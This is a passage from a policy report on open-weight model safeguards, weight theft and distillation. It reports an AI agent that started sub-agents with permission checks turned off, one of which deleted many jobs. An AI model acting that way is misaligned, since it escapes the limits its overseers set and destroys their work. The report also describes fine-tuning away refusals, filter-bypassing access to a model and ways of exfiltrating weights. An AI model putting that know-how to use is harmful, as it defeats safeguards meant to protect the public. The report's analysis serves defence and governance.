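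O'Brien and colleagues are cautious about how much protection this gives. Someone able to run a hundred training steps can probably run many thousands at little extra cost, so the main obstacle would be finding good material to train on. The research data and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material might be harder to assemble, though how much harder is unknown. The filtered models could also answer the questions when given a document containing the answer, and none of the defences withstood an attack that combined such documents with fine-tuning. But a person who already has the right document may not need much help from a model.

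A larger doubt is whether filtering works at scale. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, about 400 times as many as the models in this experiment, and bigger models may be able to infer more from whatever the filter leaves behind. OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were also discouraging. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material from the training data and roughly halved the text from several biology-related sources, but the model still did about as well on biology as OpenAI's o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in the same way. The most likely explanation is that half of such a large body of text is still enough to learn from, which would mean that only thorough filtering works.

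Filtering training data suits some dangers better than others. Making biological weapons depends on precise facts found in a small share of documents. Filtering has done little to prevent toxic language, which doesn't depend on such facts. Hacking may be the hardest case, since attackers and defenders study the same flaws, and a model trained without information about them would be little help to either. Even so, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, call data filtering the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release.

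Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models and sort them into five groups. They also checked what developers had written about each group in the documentation of ten widely downloaded language models from 2025, one per organisation.

| Safeguard | Open problems | Models whose documents mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing or filtering training data for safety | 3 | 6 of 10 |
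| Training the model to resist tampering | 3 | 0 of 10 |
| Testing what the model can do after tampering | 4 | 1 of 10 |
| Releasing in stages | 3 | 0 of 10 |
| Tracing copies and their origins | 3 | 0 of 10 |

A developer may have used a safeguard without writing about it, so the table measures only disclosure. But some of the blanks are probably there because the tools barely exist. Watermarks, hidden marks that identify a model, can disappear when users compress or fine-tune it. Working out which models on Hugging Face descend from which would take millions of comparisons with current methods. A developer could in principle publish an encrypted model and keep the key, but this works only for models with tens of millions of weights, which are tens of thousands of times smaller than Kimi K3.

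Releasing in stages is the most practical of the neglected options. A developer can offer a model through its own service for some months, watch how people misuse it, and then decide whether to publish the weights. Moonshot's eleven days of service-only access were a stage of this kind, but too short to learn much from.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Only gpt-oss has an entry for tampering tests. Developers usually measure how often a new model refuses dangerous requests, but this is a poor guide to the risk of an open-weight model, because anyone can remove its refusals. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, instead tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before OpenAI published it. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good data and several million dollars' worth of computing, but not enough to build such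 a model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals and trained it further in biology and hacking, using OpenAI's best methods. OpenAI did not release the resulting versions.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company tested whether an attacker could bring the model up to the level that OpenAI calls High. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach that level. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered model beat o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High, by one point on one test and lost on the rest. In four outside tests it did about as well as o3. In hacking, extra training barely helped, and the model completed none of the simulated networks without hints.

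The second question was whether publishing gpt-oss would add much to what other open-weight models could already do in biology. On most tests, some existing model scored about as well as gpt-oss did before the extra training. The altered version generally scored highest, beating DeepSeek's R1 by three to five points in the outside tests. Wallace and colleagues had not given the other models the same extra training, so this lead is probably exaggerated.

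OpenAI's study is good, and its method should become routine. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and the conclusion was soon out of date. In August 2025, the altered gpt-oss could not finish even an easy simulated network unaided. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 finished a 32-step simulated network without any special training by an attacker. The two tests differ, so the scores don't measure the rate of progress, but a finding of low risk clearly applies only to one model at one date.

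### Marginal risk

OpenAI's second question was about marginal risk, the harm that a model makes possible beyond what existing tools and information already allow. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), made the idea central to the debate. They ask anyone who claims that open models are dangerous to take six steps: name the threat, describe the risk without open models, describe the existing defences, show what risk open models add, consider how easily defenders could deal with that added risk, and state the assumptions. They applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse and found most of the studies incomplete. For instance, a study might show that a model can write convincing fraudulent emails, but not whether fraudsters lacked such emails before.

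How much Kimi K3 added depends heavily on which models it is compared with. It added some skill at building attacks beyond earlier open-weight models such as GLM-5.2, but none beyond closed models. Several publicly sold closed models had already completed the simulated network, the best of them in six or seven of ten attempts. But those models came with monitoring and account bans, and Kimi K3's weights did not. A fair comparison is therefore with what an attacker can do with a closed model while its safeguards are in place.

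Assessing only marginal risk can also hide a slow increase in total risk. Suppose each new open-weight model is allowed to be up to 5% more dangerous than the best one already available. Ten releases in a row could each reach that limit and pass, but the risk would then be 63% higher than at the start (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Wallace and colleagues give the same warning and recommend looking at absolute risk too. A simple remedy is to also compare each model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do with a search engine and no model.

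### A trial with novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a direct test in biology against that fixed comparison. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The participants then attempted real laboratory tasks that together imitate the work of producing a virus.

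Four of the 77 participants with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models therefore made no detectable difference to the main outcome. Models of that generation did very well on written biology tests, but answering questions about cell culture is evidently different from keeping cells alive.

Because these numbers are so small, a rough calculation gives a wide 95% range, from about 9 percentage points worse with models to about 6 points better. The trial therefore can't rule out that models nearly double a novice's chance of success. In the secondary results, people with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers' pooled estimate was a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. I read the trial as good evidence against a large effect in mid-2025 and weak evidence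 against a modest one.

The trial can't show what the models of late 2026 would do. They are better at planning and at following long procedures, and people have had another year to learn how to use them. The trial does show that a high score on a written test is not proof of practical danger, and this remains true as scores rise. The same caution applies to the statement by Bengio and colleagues that models surpass experts with doctorates on some benchmarks of biological and chemical misuse. The trial also did not include trained biologists, who might gain more or less than novices from a model's help with one difficult step.

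### The case for openness

In July 2026, companies took up the dispute in public. More than 70 signed a letter in favour of open-weight models, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, answered it days later. Anthropic sells closed models, and according to Business Standard, both it and OpenAI have reportedly asked the American government to consider restricting open releases built on unauthorised copying of their models. Advocates on both sides have commercial motives, but that doesn't make their arguments wrong.

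The arguments for and against open release start from the same facts. The developer can't see what users do with the model, which protects criminals but also lets a hospital summarise patients' notes without sending them to another company. The developer also can't withdraw the model, so a firm that builds a product on published weights doesn't have to worry that its supplier will raise the price, suddenly change the model's behaviour or cut off the firm's country in a political dispute. For a government outside the United States and China, open weights may be the only way to use advanced AI without depending on a foreign company's goodwill.

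Open release lowers prices because any hosting company can offer a published model and must compete with others that do. Low running costs help honest users as well as attackers. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% to national economies in the long run. They acknowledge that direct studies of open-weight models are scarce, so the figure only suggests what these models might contribute.

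Research also depends on access to weights. Outsiders can study a closed model only through the service its owner provides, and the owner may limit what they try. With the weights, they can examine the model's internals, repeat each other's experiments and check a developer's claims. DeepSeek's R1 gave independent safety researchers a model close to the frontier to work on, and O'Brien and colleagues published their own models so that others could investigate why filtering works. Open models also help people defend computer systems, as when Hugging Face used them in its own defence. However, some developers of open-weight models still put legal obstacles in the way of people who examine their safeguards.

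The strongest argument for publishing weights may be that it limits the concentration of power. If only three or four companies hold the most capable systems, they and the governments that can command them gain an advantage over everyone else, and nobody outside can check how they use it. This danger is as hard to measure as the danger of misuse, and policymakers who consider only misuse will always favour keeping weights closed.

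### Where the balance would change, and who would decide

Few people on either side would publish instructions for a pandemic or restrict a spelling checker. They disagree about which models between those extremes should be released. The answer depends on the severity of the possible harm as well as on the model's capability. Suppose 100 people a year attempt some crime, and an open release raises each one's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2%. That adds one success every ten years on average. If each success costs $1 million, the release has an expected cost of $100,000 a year, and almost any benefit outweighs it. If each success is a pandemic that costs $10 trillion, the expected cost is $1 trillion a year, and hardly any benefit outweighs it.

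Openness therefore stops being worthwhile at a much lower level of capability for pandemics than for fraud. Hacking lies in between, because defenders can repair software and restore systems. For biology, a reasonable limit is OpenAI's High level, at which a model gives novices real help in making a known threat, beyond what they could get elsewhere. But companies have had trouble telling when a model crosses that limit. In May 2025, Anthropic strengthened its protections for Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model gave significant help of this sort. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, also as a precaution. The laboratory trial, run at about that time, found no large effect on novices.

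Open-weight models have since had more than a year to catch up with those two systems, and on general tests they have typically needed only a few months. Either some open-weight models now have abilities that two leading companies thought unsafe to offer without special protection, or the companies were too cautious, or open-weight models lag further behind in biology than in other areas. Laboratory trials with current models would help show which is true, and would cost far less than training a frontier model. Until there are results, I would want any developer whose model matches or exceeds those systems in biology to show, with tests like OpenAI's, that its published weights would not give novices substantial help.

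Each developer currently decides for itself whether to publish a model's weights. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard in 2025, so one company could publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models includes safety measures for developers to take before release, but following it is voluntary. Some Chinese developers have voluntarily begun to withhold weights or reduce their models' hacking abilities.

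Letting many developers decide separately whether to publish weights favours release, even if all of them are conscientious. If ten companies each have a model that is too dangerous to publish, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The companies that hold back can't undo that release. Wrongly withholding a model is easier to correct, because the company can publish it later.

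Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of access that widen as a developer provides evidence of safety, with expert bodies such as the national AI institutes setting the thresholds and governments enforcing them. This puts the burden of proof on the publisher, which seems right to me for pandemic-level risks and excessive for most others. It also requires a judge whom both sides can accept. Anthropic and OpenAI can't be that judge, because they would be ruling on their competitors' products, and neither can Moonshot. A government institute has a better claim, but the two institutes that assessed Kimi K3 described what its safeguards failed to block and had no power to delay its release.

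## Theft of model weights

A company that keeps its model weights private still has to protect them from theft. A thief can gain a dangerous capability on the day training ends, before the developer has tested the model or decided who may use it.

### Why one file is worth stealing

Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, a huge collection of data and methods that researchers may have spent years refining. The weights contain the result of this work. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the standard study of weight theft, cites reports that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train, while running it cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. For the price of training GPT-4, a thief could have generated more than 15 trillion tokens with a stolen copy.

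A thief also needs to know the model's architecture, the arrangement of calculations that use the weights. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect, because many employees need to know it and an engineer can remember it. The weights are easier to guard because the file is so large and hardly anyone needs to read all of it. A thief who has the weights might also be able to work out the architecture from them.

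A stolen model, like a published one, comes without the controls its developer runs outside the model. It may also lack refusal training, in which case the thief wouldn't have to remove it. Companies keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, which don't refuse requests, for research and safety tests. They also fine-tune some models to be as dangerous as possible, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an analysis from mid-2026, recommends that companies strengthen security for these internal models first.

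Theft may also become more attractive as stricter checks on customers and better defences against distillation make it harder to use a leading model's abilities without safeguards. Anthropic makes this argument in its August 2026 Risk Report, according to ai.rud.is' summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5), based on their skills and resources. Each class can do everything the classes below it can. RAND then defined five security levels, each meant to stop the class with the same number.

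| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Examples of protection added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyists and people who attack thousands of targets at random | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, every copy tracked, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Few people with access, software that makes copying difficult, two independent layers of security |
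| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers, who can run more than 100 a year | Isolated storage, limits on output built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, tightly restricted suppliers, eight independent layers |

RAND lists 38 methods of attack in nine families. Attackers may run unauthorised code, misuse someone's credentials, break the system that checks credentials, or bypass it by finding a less protected copy of the weights. The other five families are attacks specific to AI, eavesdropping and access to isolated networks, physical intrusion, compromised suppliers, and the recruitment or blackmail of staff. Attackers have already used most of these methods against real targets. Eight of the 38 are probably feasible only for the top two classes of attacker, so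 a company that prepares only for criminals may overlook them.

The experts estimated each class's chance of success against an average technology company with basic security. For example, according to RAND's summary of the study, an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in the software that runs a model, while the most capable state would have more than an 80% chance. These figures are for a single operation, and the odds improve with repeated attempts. An attacker with a 10% chance each time is more likely than not to succeed at least once in seven independent attempts.

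Strong protection against one family of attacks doesn't make up for weak protection against another. A company may have flawless software and still lose its weights to an employee who copies them to a disk. The higher security levels therefore require several independent layers of protection, which makes their cost rise quickly.

In 2024, RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" because no combination of existing products could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. RAND expected that some of the work might take years, and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies. Jeffrey Ladish, who had worked on Anthropic's security team, estimated the time and cost in a talk that February, published as *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024). He took RAND's work to suggest that the research could take up to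 five years, and guessed that SL5 would cost about a third of an AI company's budget. He called neither figure reliable, but they suggest that SL5 would be a major industrial project.

RAND's experts largely agreed on the first two levels but disagreed deeply about the top two. Some thought the measures for SL3 would stop every attacker. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND's descriptions of SL4 and SL5 are therefore a compromise, and nobody has shown that following them would keep a company safe.

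### Where developers stand

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, leading developers have promised to protect their weights against more sophisticated attackers as their models become more dangerous. Outside estimates of their actual security have changed little. In February 2024, Ladish made an informed guess that most companies were between SL2 and SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* put them at roughly SL3 in mid-2026. On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3.

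The newspaper attributed the rating to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify it, and neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions, according to Daily Sabah. But Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, made a similar claim under her own name. She told the Financial Times that the two companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", as Gupta reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said governments should require the companies to do much more.

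Anthropic's own statements broadly support this assessment. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced stronger security for Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 is Anthropic's own standard, distinct from RAND's SL3, and covers misuse as well as theft. It is meant to stop attackers including criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. In August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its protections were not designed to stop sophisticated insiders or states that exploit previously unknown flaws, and said that no frontier developer could yet stop them.

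RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, so a company whose security standard excludes sophisticated insiders may well fall slightly short of it. Critics think Anthropic also falls short of its own standard. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that the "corporate espionage teams" Anthropic has committed to stop must include any at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. That standard is hard for Anthropic to meet because it runs its models in other companies' data centres.

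OpenAI has published less. Its Preparedness Framework, a policy for managing severe risks, requires extra security controls for any model that reaches the Critical capability level, even during development. *Closing the AI Security Gap* quotes this rule with approval but objects that the details of the controls are vague or missing.

Nobody outside the companies can check these claims properly. RAND offered its levels as guidance, not as a certification standard, so "at SL3" is an expert's judgement, not the result of a formal audit. Anthropic's August report lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to weights. It blacks out reservations about six of them without identifying which six. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a list of weaknesses would help attackers, but it leaves the public with little to compare.

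Anthropic has taken some steps towards SL4. It approves programs individually before they can run on certain machines, which RAND doesn't require below that level. It also limits outgoing data, although the network enforces those limits, not the hardware. Gladstone AI, an American consultancy, was more pessimistic. Its April 2025 report likened the laboratories' security to Swiss cheese, a description that is hard to compare with the other assessments because it doesn't correspond to a RAND level. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) cites that report to argue that governments should protect the most dangerous models like nuclear facilities.

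The evidence is good enough to conclude that neither company can reliably keep out a capable state that makes stealing their weights a priority. It is much less clear whether they can stop a highly skilled criminal group.

### The Mythos Preview incident

The best-known security failure of 2026 involved access to a model, not theft of its weights. In April, members of a private online forum began using Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day the company announced its limited release. They kept using it regularly, though not for cybersecurity, according to Bloomberg's account as relayed by SiliconANGLE (2026). One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026) explains that the group guessed where to find the model using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from the training start-up Mercor.

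Anthropic described what is almost certainly the same incident in its August report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to a model. The key worked for several weeks and gave them access to Mythos Preview for about two of those weeks. During that time, the model ran without the filters that normally block help with biological weapons. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

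The contractors obtained a key, about two weeks' use of the model and whatever answers it gave them. According to Anthropic, nobody took the weights, reached customers' data or broke into the company's core networks. Because the weights stayed on Anthropic's computers, the company could end the contractors' access as soon as it found out.

The incident is still a bad sign for the security of weights. The intruders reached a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release by going through a supplier, a less protected route and one that RAND warns about. Anthropic learned of the intrusion from an outsider. A state could presumably have done the same and might then have looked for the weights.

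### How far silence is evidence

Few thefts of weights are publicly known. In 2024, RAND counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cited a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Someone posted Meta's weights after the company had shared them with researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Neither leak is known to have involved a state breaking into the developer's systems.

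The absence of known thefts by states is weak evidence that none have happened. A spy wants to copy the weights unnoticed, and the developer still has its own copy. According to RAND, most advanced hacking campaigns last for years before anyone discovers them. National security experts also told RAND's researchers that the public never hears about the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks. Victims also have reasons to keep quiet. A hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, but the public learned of it only the following year, from the press.

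The absence of news about a theft is only weak evidence that no state has secretly stolen a frontier model. Suppose someone starts with a 30% estimate that this has happened, and thinks such a theft would have an 80% chance of staying out of the news. With no news of a theft, the estimate should fall to (0.3 × 0.8)/(0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7), or about 26%. Thousands of people would notice a public leak, so the absence of news is much stronger evidence that one hasn't happened. If a leak had only a 1% chance of going unnoticed, a 30% estimate would fall to about 0.4%. The starting figures are invented, but the contrast doesn't depend much on them.

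A developer may not know that its model weights have been stolen. Anthropic's August report describes an employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources. The company was not recording that employee's use of AI. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff noticed because the jobs had disappeared, but an intruder who only copies model weights leaves no such obvious damage.

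However, a lack of reported thefts doesn't prove that spies have succeeded undetected. Arnold, drawing on Gladstone's report, writes that Chinese intelligence probably already has access to important secrets, including weights, but he identifies no stolen model. China's Kimi K3, released three months after Mythos Preview, still lacked the older model's most dangerous hacking skill. This lag is weak evidence against a theft that Chinese companies could exploit, though a government could still be keeping a stolen copy to itself.

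If companies had to report thefts of model weights, an absence of reports would be stronger evidence that none had occurred. The Advanced AI Framework, a policy proposal published in June (Anthropic, 2026), classes the unauthorised removal of weights as a "critical safety incident". Even a strict reporting rule would reveal only the thefts that companies detect.

### How long the file takes to leave

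The size of the weights gives defenders an unusual advantage. A stolen password or design document can leave a network in less than a second, but a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. The time needed to send it out is its size divided by the speed of the connection:

Transfer time = (number of weights × bytes per weight) / bytes per second

Over an ordinary fast connection of 1 gigabit per second, a thief could copy a one-terabyte file of model weights in about 2.2 hours. At 100 kilobytes per second, the transfer would take about 116 days, giving defenders more chances to notice it. If they have a 2% chance of detecting the transfer on any given day, the thief has a 99.8% chance of finishing the fast one undetected, but only about a 10% chance of finishing the slow one.

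A slow theft also yields an older model. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models generally lag the best models by four months, so by the end of a 116-day theft, the best open-weight model might be nearly as good as the stolen one. The stolen model would still be valuable if it had a particular skill that open-weight models were slow to match.

The limit works only if it covers every way out. Ten connections at 100 kilobytes per second each would cut the transfer time from 116 days to less than 12. Compressing the weights to half a byte each would halve the time, usually with some loss of quality, and would raise the thief's chance of escaping detection from about 10% to about 31%. A limit on network traffic also can't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk, so physical security is needed as well.

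Companies can't set the limit on outgoing data as low as they like, because a commercial model has to send answers to its customers. If a million people each receive 50 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, the service sends out 200 million bytes per second, enough to carry a one-terabyte file in under an hour and a half. A cap on the whole service would therefore have to be far too loose to stop a theft. Strict caps make more sense on the individual machines that hold the weights, since each serves only some of the customers.

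RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they would be extremely useful and that companies could introduce them without much disruption. Others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would seriously obstruct legitimate work. Who is right probably depends on the kind of work. Serving text to customers needs little outgoing data per machine, but researchers often move whole models between data centres or load them onto new machines for an experiment. At 100 kilobytes per second, each copy would take almost four months. Companies therefore need faster channels for approved transfers, which attackers can try to exploit.

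Full isolation would be even more burdensome. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company doubted in May 2026 that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, by which time powerful AI might exist. By October, it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, largely to learn how much productivity it would lose. It has not published the result. It now plans to run some models in isolated environments soon and aims to complete most of a broader list of security improvements by July 2027.

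If stricter security slowed research by 10%, a company would lose about five weeks of progress in a year, or roughly 30% of a four-month lead. Ladish expected this to keep companies from reaching SL5 by themselves, since any company that adopted such security would fall behind rivals that didn't. Limits on outgoing data are a better first step than full isolation. They use the one way in which weights are easier to protect than other secrets, and companies can apply them first to machines that rarely need to send much data.

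### What a thief still lacks

To run a stolen model, a thief needs the same data-centre chips as anyone who downloads a large open-weight model. This is no obstacle for a major state, but a criminal group would probably have to rent the chips, which would give the hosting company a chance to notice suspicious activity.

The thief also needs engineers who can run the model without the developer's help, and a harness, the software that lets it carry out long tasks. The stolen copy doesn't improve when the developer releases a better version. If open-weight models catch up four months after a model's release, stealing it on release day gives the thief about a four-month lead over everyone who relies on open-weight models. Stealing it two months before release gives a lead of about six months. A capable thief can extend this lead by training the model further or using it to improve other models,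 so a state with a strong AI industry gains much more than a gang does.

The danger from a stolen model depends as much on how widely the thief shares the weights as on who the thief is. A state has good reasons to keep a stolen model secret, since publishing it would alert the victim and give the same capability to the state's own rivals. Such a theft adds only one holder, though that holder may be powerful and hostile. If each holder poses a 0.1% risk per year, a sixth holder raises the total yearly risk from 0.5% to 0.6%, while a leak to a thousand people raises it to 63%.

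These figures count all holders equally, but a hostile state may be far more dangerous than the average holder. It can use a stolen model for espionage or military planning for months while the victim believes it is still ahead. After a public leak, defenders know they need to hurry, so governments can warn hospitals and banks, and software makers can fix vulnerabilities sooner. After a secret theft, defenders don't know that the buffer has ended for one very capable attacker, and the victim's government can't consider retaliating.

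A secret theft can also turn into a public leak. In 2017, unknown people published hacking tools they had taken from the US National Security Agency. The WannaCry attack used one of these tools and infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, according to a count RAND cites. The agency had strong reasons to protect the tools and more experience of doing so than any AI company. A state that steals weights has to guard them against other spies and its own insiders, and the original developer cannot control how well it does this.

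## Copying a model through its outputs

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, can give a rival some of a closed model's abilities without stealing its weights. Security against theft doesn't stop it, because the developer sells access to those answers.

### How distillation works

Engineers call the original model the teacher and the new one the student. They send the teacher a large set of prompts, such as programming tasks, and save its answers. Training then adjusts the student's weights to make those answers more likely. For each token in the teacher's answers, the penalty is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the student gave to that token. The penalty falls from about 2.3 at a probability of 10% to about 0.7 at 50%. Over many examples, the student also gets better at similar prompts outside the original set.

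In the original version of distillation, from 2015, the student learned the teacher's probabilities for all possible next tokens. Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal enough information for this, as Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Copying a rival's model therefore usually means training on its finished text. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, developers also use stronger models to remove errors from training data and to grade a student's attempts at difficult tasks.

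Distillation is an ordinary technique that developers use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and OpenAI sells tools for it. The dispute is over distilling another company's model without permission. American companies' terms forbid customers from using a model's answers to build a competing one, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China.

An ability transfers well when a written answer displays it. A worked solution to a mathematics problem contains the steps a student needs to learn, while a fact that appears in none of the answers doesn't transfer. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek's R1 with smaller models trained on its answers:

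| Model | Weights used per token | Mathematics test (MATH) | Science test (GPQA Diamond) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Large student | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Medium student | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Small student | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps most of R1's score in mathematics but does little better than guessing on the science questions, which have four options each. Skill at long tasks, such as repairing a large program, is also harder to copy, because models learn it largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training rewards the successful ones. The student has to make its own attempts, so its developer must still pay for them.

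A student model doesn't necessarily inherit its teacher's safeguards. Training on the teacher's answers doesn't copy its filters or account bans. The student learns to refuse dangerous requests only if its training data includes refusals, and a developer who wants a model that is good at programming has no reason to collect them. A copied model can still be safe if its developer adds safeguards, but the developer decides which limits to include. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude write censorship-safe answers to politically sensitive questions, probably to teach its own models to avoid those subjects.

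### The accusations

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic traced the accounts through network addresses and data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax while the copying was still under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

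Earlier that month, OpenAI had accused DeepSeek employees of getting around its access restrictions and writing code to collect American models' answers for distillation. It made the accusation in a memo to a US House committee, according to a Reuters report in The News, *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts but did not name a company.

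On 8 September, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said that the six had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They also listed the American models that several of the companies had used. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

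In the advisory, the agencies say that DeepSeek copied several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Their list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or combined several campaigns into one, but the error makes the rest of the list less reliable. They also infer from the scale and sophistication of the copying that it was central to the companies' work, although a large amount of copied text may add little to a model.

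China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusation the next day as baseless and without legal foundation. According to the translation in National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry called distillation a neutral and common practice and accused Washington of double standards, saying that American companies also distil Chinese models. It offered talks but threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The ministry did not say whether the six companies had trained on American models' answers. The companies did not respond to requests for comment, according to The Business Times' *China 'willing' to hold AI talks with US despite row over models* (2026).

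All the accusers have an interest in the matter. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they named, and Anthropic used its findings to argue for limits on chip exports to China. The agencies serve a rival government. Outsiders can't inspect the account records, so they have to take the attributions largely on trust. But Anthropic and OpenAI each detected DeepSeek on their own systems, and even critics of the accusers accept that Chinese companies distil. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by one such critic, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, says that Zyphra distils too because it is much cheaper than paying human experts. The evidence that copying happens is therefore good, but it is much less certain how much copying has contributed to Chinese progress.

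### How much copying explains

Open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, have recently trailed closed ones by about four months. If the lag is this short because of copying, blocking copying would give defenders more time to prepare, but it would change little if the lag is short because of the research, engineering and computing power of the developers of open models.

CNAS argues that copying matters a great deal. It relies on Lambert's estimate that the exchanges reported by Anthropic contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with about 6.4 billion in the worked examples used to train R1. But MiniMax and Moonshot accounted for nearly all of the tokens in the reported exchanges. At Lambert's assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's share was only 1.5 to 3.8 billion. Interconnects judges that DeepSeek's data would have a negligible effect on its next model,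 but says the other two companies' data could meaningfully improve a model's later training.

The Zyphra researcher thinks that people have exaggerated the effect, because copied examples mostly give a model a starting point and the large gains come afterwards from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained an experimental version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples, which was less efficient but showed that even the starting point is optional. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, adds that copying matters less as developers do more reinforcement learning, although it remains useful when a model enters a new field. He also doubts the agencies' claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 appeared only in June 2026 and Kimi K3 in mid-July, which left little time for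 the data to have any effect.

Both sides cite the weakness of China's data industry. American developers buy worked examples from specialised companies that employ programmers, doctors and other experts, and China has few such suppliers. CNAS takes this as a sign that Chinese developers depend on copying. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, based partly on visits to most of the leading Chinese developers, agrees that some independent companies copy because they lack good data. But the article predicts that a Chinese data industry would grow quickly if copying became impossible, so a cut-off would be a temporary setback. Developers inside large technology companies would suffer least because they have data from their parent companies' other businesses.

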